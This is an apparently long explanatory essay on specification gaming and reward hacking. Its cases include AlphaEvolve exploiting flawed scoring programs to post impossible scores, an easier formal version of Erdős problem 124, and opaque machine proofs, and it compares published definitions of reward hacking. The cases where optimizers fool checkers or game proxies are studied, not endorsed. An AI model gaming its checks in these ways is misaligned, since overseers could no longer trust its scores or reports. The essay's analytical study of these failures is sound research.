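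It appeared in the first problem they tried. The overlap between a function $f$ and a copy of itself shifted by $t$ is $\int f(x)f(x+t)\,dx$. The problem is to find how large the smallest overlap for $t$ from 0 to 1 can be, divided by the square of $\int |f(x)|\,dx$. Earlier work had found a function for which this ratio is about 0.37 and had proved that it never exceeds 0.411.

The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals from values at sample points. The search always ended with a highly irregular function whose computed score was impossibly high. A simpler function, $\cos^2(100\pi x)$, shows how this can happen. It equals 1 at every multiple of 0.01, so a program that samples only those points computes an average of 1, although the true average is ½.

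If they tried the problem again, Georgiev and colleagues would allow only bounded step functions, which are constant on intervals of a fixed width. The overlap of such a function with its shifted copy is piecewise linear in $t$, so the smallest overlap must occur at one of finitely many values of $t$, and a finite sum gives the overlap at each. This keeps the goal and the arithmetic the same but limits the search to candidates that the program can score correctly. The restriction loses little, because narrow steps can approximate other functions closely. Step functions still set new records on related problems, including one record with a function of 50,000 parts.

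In another problem, AlphaEvolve had to find the smallest possible share of triangles (three points all linked to one another) in a large network, for every possible share of links. The 100 networks it returned were all genuine, but there was an error in how the scoring program joined them up. The program plotted each network's share of triangles against its share of links, connected the dots with straight lines and rewarded a small area underneath.

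Straight lines between achievable results are accurate only if every point on them is also achievable, which is false here. Suppose the points of a network fall into two equal groups, with every possible link between the groups and none inside them. The network then has half of all possible links and no triangles. With three equal groups, it has two thirds of the possible links and 2/9 of the possible triangles. The midpoint of the straight line between these two results has 58.3% of the links and 11.1% of the triangles, but a theorem by Alexander Razborov shows that a network with that share of links must have at least 11.9% of the triangles. The search placed its networks where the straight lines removed the most area from under the true curve, and its total area was smaller than the true minimum.

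The corrected program draws a horizontal line to the left of each dot, because removing links never adds triangles. It draws a line with a slope of 3 to the right, because triangles cannot increase faster than that. With the same two networks, it shows only that 22.2% is achievable at the halfway point. This figure is nearly twice the true minimum, but it is achievable, and more networks narrow the gap. The corrected program is therefore an exact check, and AlphaEvolve converged to the right curve when using it.

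Both times, the scores beat a proven limit, which showed they were false. On an open problem, a false record can stay within the proven limits and look real. In the overlap problem, for example, a false score of 0.40 would have looked like a discovery.

Georgiev and colleagues therefore took precautions on other problems. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, they wrote a fast scoring program that rounds its numbers and a slower one that uses exact fractions. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, they checked that every contact fell inside a box 100 units wide, so that the search could not exploit rounding errors with nearly parallel cylinders.

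Rounding errors matter less if a theorem can show that an exact solution lies nearby. The *kissing number* is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve's arrangements sometimes left minute overlaps, but if these totalled less than about $10^{-20}$, simple mathematical results could turn the arrangement into an exact one. In 11 dimensions this raised the record from 592 spheres to 593. For some arrangements of points on a sphere, the researchers accepted any error below a looser threshold of $10^{-8}$ and left the proof that an exact solution lies nearby to future work.

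A surprising score can also mean that the researchers are wrong. In a problem about polynomials whose roots sum to zero, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew which pairs of constants made a certain inequality true. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out every other pair, but for some pairs it found none. For polynomials of degree 5, they had thought that one constant had to be at least 0.6, but it could be as low as about 0.543. They had overlooked that an odd number of nonzero real roots cannot sum to zero if they are all equally far from zero. Another mathematician, Tang, later proved the corrected inequalities.

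### Counting multiplications for 4×4 matrices

DeepMind's AlphaTensor, published in 2022, turned the search for matrix multiplication methods into a single-player game. Each move adds one multiplication and subtracts a point, and the player wins when the moves together satisfy the Brent equations. Each win gives a provably correct method and a score that accurately reflects how many multiplications it uses.

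For 4×4 matrices, the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas and Pernet, 2025) gives the later counts. All the methods in the table work when the entries are themselves matrices, so a program can apply them repeatedly to multiply large matrices.

| Method | Multiplications | Where it works |
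|---|---|---|
| Strassen's method, applied twice | 49 | Any number system |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0 |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers |
| Dumas and Pernet (2025) | 48 | Anything except characteristic 2 |

The method with the fewest multiplications does not give correct products for ordinary numbers. AlphaEvolve's method does, but its coefficients are complex, and a complex multiplication usually takes three or four real ones. Its 48 multiplications could therefore require 144 to 192 real ones on real matrices, far more than the schoolbook method's 64.

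Dumas and Pernet removed this drawback by finding a symmetry of the problem that turns AlphaEvolve's method into one with rational coefficients. They did the same for the product of a 3×4 and a 4×7 matrix, where the record had fallen from 66 multiplications to 63 with complex coefficients. Neither change reduced the number of multiplications, so a search scored only on that number would not have registered either as an improvement.

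The count was still 48 in March 2026, when *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) improved the accuracy instead. The Brent equations assume exact arithmetic, so checking them does not reveal rounding errors. Strassen's method, for example, computes $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$ by adding $a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22})$ to $(a_{11}+a_{12})b_{22}$. If $a_{11}=b_{12}=1$, $a_{12}=0$ and $b_{22}=10^{17}$, the right answer is 1. A computer that keeps about 16 digits rounds $1-10^{17}$ to $-10^{17}$, so Strassen's method returns 0, while the schoolbook method returns 1.

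The score also leaves out additions. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices of single numbers by applying Strassen's method twice takes 49 multiplications and 198 additions and subtractions, or 247 operations in all, compared with 112 for the schoolbook method.

Even on large matrices, going from 49 multiplications to 48 saves little. If a 4096×4096 matrix is split into 4×4 grids of blocks six times, until only single numbers remain, using 48 multiplications at each split instead of 49 saves about 12% of the total. A practical routine would switch to the schoolbook method much earlier. If it switched at blocks of 256×256, it would split only twice and save about 4%, not counting any time spent on extra additions or moving data.

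In a separate experiment, DeepMind added the measured running time on a particular chip to AlphaTensor's reward. The resulting methods multiplied large matrices faster on that chip than Strassen's method applied twice, but methods tuned for one type of chip did less well on another. Because additions and memory traffic take time, rewarding running time accounts for both without listing them separately. It still leaves out accuracy and memory use.

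For someone who wants to multiply large matrices quickly, a lower multiplication count has some value, and leaving speed or accuracy out of the score is an omission. The complex-valued method is closer to substitution for a user with real matrices, who gains nothing from its low count. Georgiev and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve can optimize several measures at once, so a team could include accuracy or the number of additions in its score. It would first have to decide how many additions one multiplication is worth, which differs from chip to chip.

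### Erdős problem 124

An exact count can also mislead when people use it as evidence for a broader claim. One problem in Georgiev and colleagues' collection is to find a set of $N$ numbers modulo a prime $p$, with $N$ close to $\sqrt p$, that has both few different sums and few different products. The best known constructions give about $N^{3/2}$, and for primes around a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better.

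The counts were correct, but mathematicians want to know how they grow as $N$ increases without limit. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the improvement came from the small size of the sets and would not last as $N$ grew. It depended on $\log\log N$ being small, and $\log\log N$ grows extremely slowly. It is about 2.3 for the sets AlphaEvolve used and only about 5.4 when $N$ is $10^{100}$. If the counts matter only as a sign of a better growth rate, optimizing them is a substitution.

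Formal proofs can go wrong in a similar way if the proved statement is easier than the intended one. In November 2025, the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved problem 124 on a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was written in Lean, so a machine could check every step.

The problem starts with a set of whole numbers $d_1,\dots,d_r$, all at least 3, for which

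$$\frac{1}{d_1-1}+\dots+\frac{1}{d_r-1}\ge 1.$$

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since ½ + ⅓ + ⅙ = 1. In the version Aristotle proved, every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of these bases. The zeroth power counts, so each base contributes a 1 to the available terms.

With those 1s in the list, the proof is short. By *Brown's criterion*, if a list of whole numbers in increasing order begins with 1 and no term exceeds the sum of all earlier terms by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of terms from the list. For any term $x$, the powers of $d$ below $x$ add up to at least $(x-1)/(d-1)$. Adding this over all the bases gives at least $x-1$, as the criterion requires.

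A 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had posed a harder problem, in which the bases have no common factor and the answer must stay the same when the smallest powers of each base are unavailable. Without the 1s, the same calculation for 3, 4 and 7 guarantees only $x-4$, so the argument fails.

Lean had therefore verified a correct proof of one version of the problem. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős website, commented on the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat forum. He confirmed that the formal statement matched a question Erdős had asked in at least one source, but added that it was the easier of two versions and that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. He compared the solved problem to a mathematical competition problem in difficulty and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously before.

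Terence Tao gave a similar account, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and without it the problem followed from Brown's criterion. Nobody had noticed this until the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, which found and formalized a solution within hours.

It is less clear whether Erdős meant to ask the easy question. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it in two collections published in 1997, but called this pure speculation. Bloom also pointed to weak evidence that Erdős did mean the easy question. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, so its four authors may have overlooked it.

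If the stated objective was the question on the website, no checker wrongly accepted the proof. If people wanted an answer to that question only as progress on the harder one, the proof substituted an easier problem for the one they cared about. But the easy version was still unsolved until Aristotle solved it. One participant in the forum discussion argued that solving such problems leaves a higher proportion of interesting ones on the list.

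The classification changes if the mistake is in the translation of the problem into Lean. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translation can therefore turn a hard statement into a trivial one. If the stated objective is the question in ordinary language, the Lean check then gives false credit, and the case counts as a fooled checker. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, raised this concern in the same discussion. Before anyone celebrated, he wanted someone familiar with the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right. He also wanted to know whether the problem had already been solved in the literature.

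Lean cannot make these checks because they require knowing what the problem was for. Bloom had already done some of this work for the website. According to Quanta Magazine, Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Joseph Myers, another participant in the forum discussion, noted that when a literal statement is much easier than intended, people can often reformulate it to rule out the easy argument.

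A benchmark can also exclude easy problems in advance. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems for their mathematical interest and difficulty. An AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. Choosing problems this way makes a solution more likely to be valuable, but it depends on one expert's judgement.

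### Proofs that explain little

Mathematicians may still be disappointed by a correct proof of the intended statement if they can't learn anything from it.

A formal proof consists of instructions for a computer and can be hard to read. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) reports that problem 728 was the first Erdős problem people regarded as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof, which Sothanaphan then translated into ordinary mathematics to make it more accessible. The translation did not make the result more certain, so a score based on Lean alone would give the translation no credit.

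In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston argued that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only part of this. One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by using a computer to check a very large number of cases. Thurston thought their proof was controversial because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true and could not learn this from the computer's work. He thought the controversy had little to do with whether the proof was correct.

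The same complaint came up in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems in an evaluation, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of the writer looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

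This is one reader's reaction to one paper, reported second-hand within days of the release. It does not establish that the paper was correct, so the reader may have been objecting to a bad proof rather than an obscure one. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had been checked in Lean in some form. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that an independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

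The manuscripts therefore have to be judged one at a time. An unformalized proof with a sign error fails by the ordinary standard of mathematics. A formalized proof of the right statement meets that standard, so any complaint must be about something else, such as its novelty, importance or clarity. Techno-Science also notes that a check in Lean does not establish novelty or importance.

One reply to Thurston is that a verified truth is a discovery even if it enlightens no one. Appel and Haken's theorem was true in 1976 even though readers found the proof unsatisfying. Other mathematicians can rely on a theorem without following its proof, and they can stop looking for counterexamples. Understanding can also come later, once people know the theorem is true.

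An experiment with AlphaEvolve provides some support for this reply. Georgiev and colleagues asked it for a *Nikodym set*, a set of points in a finite plane that, for every point in the plane, contains almost all of some line through that point. Without a hint, it found only sets of size $q^2-O(q\log q)$, where $q$ is the number of elements in the underlying number system. The researchers then told it that sets of size about $q^2-q^{3/2}$ existed, but not how to construct them. It immediately found sets of size $q^2-cq^{3/2}$ for a small constant $c$, and eventually matched the size in the hint. Knowing that something is possible can therefore help a search even if nobody explains why, though the experiment tested a program rather than a human mathematician.

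AlphaEvolve's results have also led to explanations. In three dimensions, its Nikodym sets used complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The researchers replaced these with simpler surfaces, added some ideas from probability, and obtained a construction that improved on the best one known. For a related problem in four dimensions, another AI system, Deep Think, worked out a proof for AlphaEvolve's construction and found a connection to elliptic curves, which explained why the size of the sets did not follow a simple polynomial formula. The proof was too difficult for the system that produced formal Lean proofs, so the researchers checked it by hand.

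In AlphaEvolve's standard setup, the evolved programs are often hard to interpret. Georgiev and colleagues also found that they could seek more understandable results by asking for a single program that worked for many sizes of a problem and scoring it on all of them. This was harder for AlphaEvolve, but it produced some of the results they found most exciting. The score rewarded generality, which often comes with a simpler idea, but it still did not measure understanding directly.

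OpenAI later took steps in the same direction. Free Press Journal reports that people edited the manuscript on the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable, that OpenAI published shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for ten families of results, and that it plans to fund workshops on understanding the major results.

The reply depends on people still looking for an explanation after a machine has settled the question. Thurston's own experience gives some reason to doubt that they will. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the field, although many interesting questions remained. Thurston thought this was partly because of how he wrote up the results, which gave readers little of the understanding behind them. If hundreds of machine proofs had the same effect, they would add theorems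 but reduce the effort people put into explaining them, much as optimizing the recommender raised revenue but reduced diversity.

A verified but unreadable proof still gives mathematicians something they wanted if they want to know whether a statement is true, so the missing explanation is an omission. On Thurston's view it is closer to a substitution, at least for theorems that matter mainly for what people expect to learn by proving them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could follow would be an example, since many mathematicians already believe the hypothesis and hope that a proof will bring new ideas. Even that proof would have some value, because many published theorems assume the hypothesis.

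## What the published definitions say

Whether a correct but unreadable proof counts as specification gaming depends partly on the definition. Most published definitions cover the simulated hand that only appeared to hold an object (a fooled checker) and the boat that circled for points (substitution). The definitions differ on whether to include the robot that delivers its box but breaks a vase on the way (omission). Some compare the result with what the designers intended, others with a second reward function or with what another system would have achieved.

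### Intended outcomes and unintended routes

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design process went wrong. Designers have chosen the wrong objective function if maximizing it does harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They describe two ways this can happen. *Negative side effects* occur when the objective focuses on one task and ignores the rest of the environment. *Reward hacking* occurs when the objective has an easy solution that formally maximizes it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent".

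Amodei and colleagues use the vase as an example of a side effect, so they don't class its omission from the objective as reward hacking. The boat's circling is reward hacking, because it is an easy way to collect points and defeats the purpose of a race. The hovering hand is also reward hacking if its formal objective was the evaluator's approval. Amodei and colleagues give similar examples, such as a cleaning robot that covers messes with material it can't see through, or hides so that people can't tell it about new ones.

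They separate the two for a practical reason. Knocking over furniture is bad for almost any task, so a method that stops a painting robot from doing it might also work for a cleaning robot, whereas a loophole like the lagoon exists only in one game. The two categories do not cover every omission. A side effect is a harmful change to the environment, but the working code that METR's reviewers rejected because its documentation fell short of the projects' requirements had not damaged anything.

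Krakovna and colleagues ask whether the system achieved the intended outcome, so whether the vase case counts as specification gaming depends on what the designers intended. If they intended only for the box to be on the other side of the room, the robot succeeded. If they also intended for the room to be undamaged, the robot satisfied the reward without achieving the intended outcome, which is specification gaming. The definition does not specify how many of the designers' wishes are part of the intended outcome.

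In their discussion of the Lego brick, they write that a fuller specification would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. These missing conditions are part of what it means to stack one brick on another, but keeping a vase intact is not part of what it means to move a box. This suggests a narrow reading, which also fits Krakovna and Kumar's 2019 mapping, where side effects have a separate entry. But the post also says the flip came at the expense of what the designer "actually cares about", and a designer may care about keeping the vase intact. The narrow reading still seems better, because the wide one would count almost any disappointing result as gaming.

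Krakovna and colleagues deliberately interpret the other half of their definition, the specification, broadly. It includes the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead exploited a simulator bug, hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. They count this as a misspecified task because the designers had made a false assumption about the simulated physics. They also include tampering with the objective itself. For example, a navigation system meant to satisfy its users could nudge them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

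This breadth is needed to cover cases where an incorrect solution passes a faulty check. The matrix procedure with six multiplications did not meet the team's request for correct products. It satisfied a literal specification only if that specification included the faulty tests.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent collection that Krakovna co-authored, treats reward hacking and specification gaming as the same thing. It defines them as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and notes that the system is often optimizing the objective exactly as specified. This definition therefore clearly includes substitution.

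Two of their 26 anecdotes show what they mean. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a maze and return to the surface. Programs do this too rarely to learn from it, so researchers commonly reward the game score, which also counts killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed in the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. In the other anecdote, researchers rewarded teams of programs in the battle game StarCraft II for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy shields grow back, so the programs let them recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the units. Both scores were accurate, but the researchers wanted the kills and the damage mainly as signs of progress towards winning.

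Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into flaws in the reward and gaps in the environment's constraints, and they call the boundary fuzzy. They sort cases by the type of repair needed, which does not separate false scores from true ones. They put the hovering hand in the same group as the boat because in both cases the designers needed to change what they were rewarding.

Their definition concerns the route to the reward, so it covers some omissions from the objective. In one of their examples, a robot saves time by driving through a vase, which is an unintended route. In another, a household robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter hides things in the wrong cabinets. Its owners may like the clear floor, but they also wanted to be able to find their belongings. Code that passes its tests in the ordinary way but lacks documentation involves no unintended route, and the definition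 does not address it. Yoon and colleagues apply "reward hacking" to one-word answers that meet a constraint, which fits this broad usage.

### Hackable pairs

Intentions are hard to put into a theorem, so Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions instead. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the total rewards that policy $\pi$ can expect under each function. The two functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

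$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward function and a true reward function are *unhackable* if no switch from one policy to another would increase the proxy reward and reduce the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, so the true rewards are $[1,1,1]$. The proxy $[1,1,0]$ leaves out the kitchen, and the proxy $[1,0,0]$ leaves out both the bedroom and the kitchen.

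| Rooms cleaned | True value | Proxy [1,1,0] | Proxy [1,0,0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With $[1,1,0]$, a higher proxy value never goes with a lower true value, so the pair is unhackable. With $[1,0,0]$, cleaning the attic has a higher proxy value than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen but a lower true value, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a proxy can safely leave things out as long as their combined value is no greater than the value of any single thing it includes.

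Wrong weights can have the same effect as omissions. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are $[1, 1.5, 2]$, the equal weights $[1, 1, 1]$ are still unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the equal weights are hackable, because they give the attic and bedroom together a score of 2 and the kitchen a score of 1, although the attic and bedroom are worth only 2.5.

Hackability is a property of the two functions and does not show what the robot will do. Skalse and colleagues write that it is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A robot trained on the hackable proxy $[1,0,0]$ may start out idle and learn to clean the attic, which raises the true value from 0 to 1. It does harm only if it gives up something better, such as cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, to clean the attic alone. A robot trained on the unhackable proxy $[1,1,0]$ may never clean the kitchen, because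 doing so earns nothing.

The vase example works the same way. Suppose a delivered box is worth 10 to the designers, breaking the vase subtracts 4, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise. Any delivery is worth at least 6 to the designers and any failure to deliver is worth at most 0, so the pair of reward functions is unhackable, even though the robot has no reason to spare the vase. The pair becomes hackable if the vase is worth more than the delivery, or if a bonus for speed makes the route through the vase score higher than the route around it.

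These verdicts apply to a *deterministic* robot, which always does the same thing in the same situation. If the robot can also choose at random, almost every imperfect proxy is hackable. For example, a careless policy that always delivers the box and always breaks the vase has a proxy value of 1 and a true value of 6. A careful policy that delivers nine times in ten and never breaks anything has a proxy value of 0.9 and a true value of 9, so the worse policy scores higher on the proxy. The same reversal occurs however little the vase is worth, provided the careful policy fails rarely enough.

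Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for environments with finitely many states and actions. If two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, then either one gives every policy the same value or the two rank all policies in the same order. The proof relies on a policy's value being a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. Randomizing allows small changes to these frequencies in any direction. Unless value increases in the same direction under both reward functions, some small change raises it under one and lowers it under the other.

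Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not avoid the problem. But for any finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, an unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

The hand, the boat and the vase all involve hackable pairs on the full set of policies, so the definition does not distinguish between them. On omission, Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if the true reward expresses broad human values.

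They also say their definition is arguably too strict. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a solution to climate change, so it hardly matters that the proxy would undervalue one. They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true values differ only slightly, or giving more weight to policies that training is likely to encounter.

The definition also doesn't specify which two functions to compare. If they are the score that the checker records and the stated objective, a hackable pair means that the checker could be fooled. If they are the stated objective and the ideal one, it means that the objective is incomplete. Calling a reward "hackable" therefore doesn't specify which of these problems it has.

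### Worse than a reference

To say that hacking has occurred, one needs a threshold for poor performance. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, take it from a *reference policy*, which they call the base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. Their definition has two parts. The proxy $\tilde R$ must be positively correlated with the true reward $R$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and the policy $\pi$ that results from optimizing the proxy must do worse than the reference on the true reward:

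$$\operatorname{corr}_{\text{ref}}(\tilde R, R) = r > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R).$$

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) restates the second condition in this form and builds on it.

The correlation requirement excludes objectives that were never reasonable. A program that maximizes $-R$ does badly on $R$, but nobody would have chosen $-R$ as a stand-in for $R$. The threshold excludes results that are only mediocre. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast a language model that ends up writing nonsense, a clear case of hacking, with one whose answers are unremarkable but not obviously bad.

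Laidlaw and colleagues test a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But cars that maximize average speed could end up blocking the on-ramps to a highway, as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) explain in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Laidlaw and colleagues report the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in language-model training. The correlation held under the reference policy but broke down under optimization, and the true reward fell below the reference policy's.

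Moya and colleagues' digit task also meets both conditions. Their figures imply that, before reinforcement learning, the correlation between passing the verifier and being fully correct was about 0.44. After training, the model gave far fewer correct answers than the reference did.

Whether the hovering hand counts as hacking depends on the reference. If the reference is a person who operates the hand and usually grasps the object, hovering is worse and counts as hacking. If the reference is an untrained hand that never grasps anything, the true reward never varies, so the correlation is undefined and the definition does not apply. The boat counts as hacking if the reference is human players who finish the race.

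The choice of reference policy can also change whether the robot that breaks the vase counts as hacking. With the same values as before, that robot achieves 6. It is hacking compared with a human carrier who always delivers the box safely, which achieves 10, but an improvement over an older robot that breaks nothing and delivers the box only half the time, which achieves 5. The correlation test cannot detect damage that the reference policy never causes. Neither reference policy here ever breaks the vase, so the incomplete reward is perfectly correlated with the true one in both comparisons.

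The definition can be applied by analogy to the recommender that traded diversity for revenue, with its starting state as the reference. Near that state, utility rises with the proxy, as the definition requires. Utility climbs from 16 to 20, where the proxy is 10, and then falls to 14.14. It drops below its starting value only after the proxy passes 14, so only optimization beyond that point counts as hacking, although the designers have been losing value since the proxy passed 10. If the reference state had higher utility, hacking would begin earlier. For example, with a reference state of 3 units each of revenue and engagement and a utility of 18.81, it would begin at a proxy of about 12.8.

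A purely regressional loss never counts as reward hacking when the reference is a random pick. When the omitted part of the goal was independent of the proxy, the selected candidate fell short of the best one but still beat a random pick, and under the definition, falling short of the best is not enough to count as hacking. Selection did worse than a random pick only when the proxy was negatively correlated with the goal. Such a proxy fails the definition's first condition, so that result is not reward hacking either.

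Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a looser standard for a related term, calling a proxy *misspecified* if the best policy for the proxy is not also best for the true reward. By analogy, this definition covers the regressional loss, since the candidate with the highest measured score is usually not the most valuable. It also covers the robot that leaves the kitchen dirty, even though its proxy is unhackable. They use "reward hacking" itself informally, for proxies that fail to produce the desired behaviour when a system optimizes them.

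Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to using hackability or a reference policy to measure harm. Knowing that a pair is hackable does not tell us whether the resulting behaviour is beneficial, detrimental or catastrophic. A policy that does worse than the reference may still be harmless, because the reference may be very good. A single threshold also groups policies that narrowly miss it with disastrous ones.

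They therefore use two fixed points. The *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$ is what the designers can expect if they deploy no system, and anything lower is detrimental. The *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a very simple course of events that has no connection with what people want, such as a world whose contents change at random. Expected performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

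$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

In the worked example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A system with an expected value of 7 has undone about a tenth of what people had, and one with an expected value of 3.9 has undone half. The same scale distinguishes a broken vase from the loss of a city. If nothing changed without the recommender, its baseline would be 16, so stopping at 20 would be beneficial and continuing to 14.14 would be detrimental.

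This scale rates a loss regardless of its cause. Fooling a checker and optimizing an incomplete objective get the same rating if they do the same damage, and fooling a checker without doing damage gets no rating. Marklund and colleagues were defining catastrophe rather than gaming, so this is not a flaw. But a severe outcome does not show that gaming occurred, and optimizing an incomplete objective can do more damage than fooling a checker.

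### Gaming and effort substitution

Researchers who study targets in public services have separate names for two problems that AI researchers often combine. In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, Kelman and Friedman (2009) define *gaming* as making performance on the measured dimension appear to have improved when it has not, and *effort substitution* as reducing effort on unmeasured dimensions. A hospital would be gaming a waiting-time target if it recorded false waiting times, and substituting effort if it met the target by taking staff away from other patients.

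Gaming in this sense means fooling the checker. Effort substitution covers omissions in which pursuing the measured quantity draws effort away from the rest, as when tasks compete for attention in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of teachers. Despite its name, it also applies when the measured quantity is wanted for its own sake. The boat is another example, because its points were real and it put no effort into finishing the race. Effort substitution does not cover omissions that leave the unmeasured part no worse than it would have been without the target, as in the independent case, because nobody has reduced any effort.

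Kelman and Friedman looked for gaming and effort substitution in England, where the National Health Service had set a target that no emergency patient should wait more than four hours. They found no evidence of either in data from all 155 hospital trusts, and waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006. A partial measure under strong pressure therefore does not always produce detectable harm.

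Others disagree about what happened in those hospitals. A University of Auckland briefing on a similar six-hour target in New Zealand refers to well-documented gaming of such targets in England. The two sides disagree about the evidence but define gaming in much the same way. Not all researchers separate effort substitution from gaming, however. *Explaining Effort Substitution in Performance Systems* (Benaine and Kroll, 2018) presents its study of effort substitution as a contribution to a theory of "performance gaming".

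### The verdicts

Kelman and Friedman distinguish false scores from true ones, while Amodei and colleagues distinguish loopholes in the task from damage outside it. The two distinctions therefore classify the boat differently, because its score is true but comes from a loophole. In the table's vase example, the vase stands on the robot's quickest route, and the robot breaks it to save time.

| Definition | Fooled checker: the hovering hand | Substitution: the circling boat | Omission: the broken vase |
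|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues: reward hacking | Yes | Yes | No, a side effect |
| Krakovna and colleagues: specification gaming | Yes | Yes | Only if an intact vase was part of the intended outcome; silent on how to decide |
| Skalse and colleagues: hackable pair | Hackable | Hackable | Hackable; silent in all three cases on whether hacking occurred |
| Laidlaw and colleagues: reward hacking | Yes, if the reference policy can grasp; silent if it never does | Yes, if the reference policy races better | Only if the reference policy achieves more overall |
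| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues: misspecified proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the robot could have delivered the box safely |
| Dharna and colleagues: reward hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an unintended route; silent on results that merely lack something |
| Marklund and colleagues: catastrophic performance | Silent on the cause | Silent on the cause | Silent on the cause; rates only the size of the loss |
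| Kelman and Friedman: gaming or effort substitution | Gaming | Effort substitution | Effort substitution, if haste reduced the robot's care |

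## Designer's intent or stated objective as the standard of failure

The definitions differ most on the broken vase. The robot did everything it was rewarded for, so anyone who calls the delivery a failure is judging it by something the designers wanted but did not write down. Whether that is fair depends on whether the robot should be judged by the stated objective or by the designers' intent.

### The case for the stated objective

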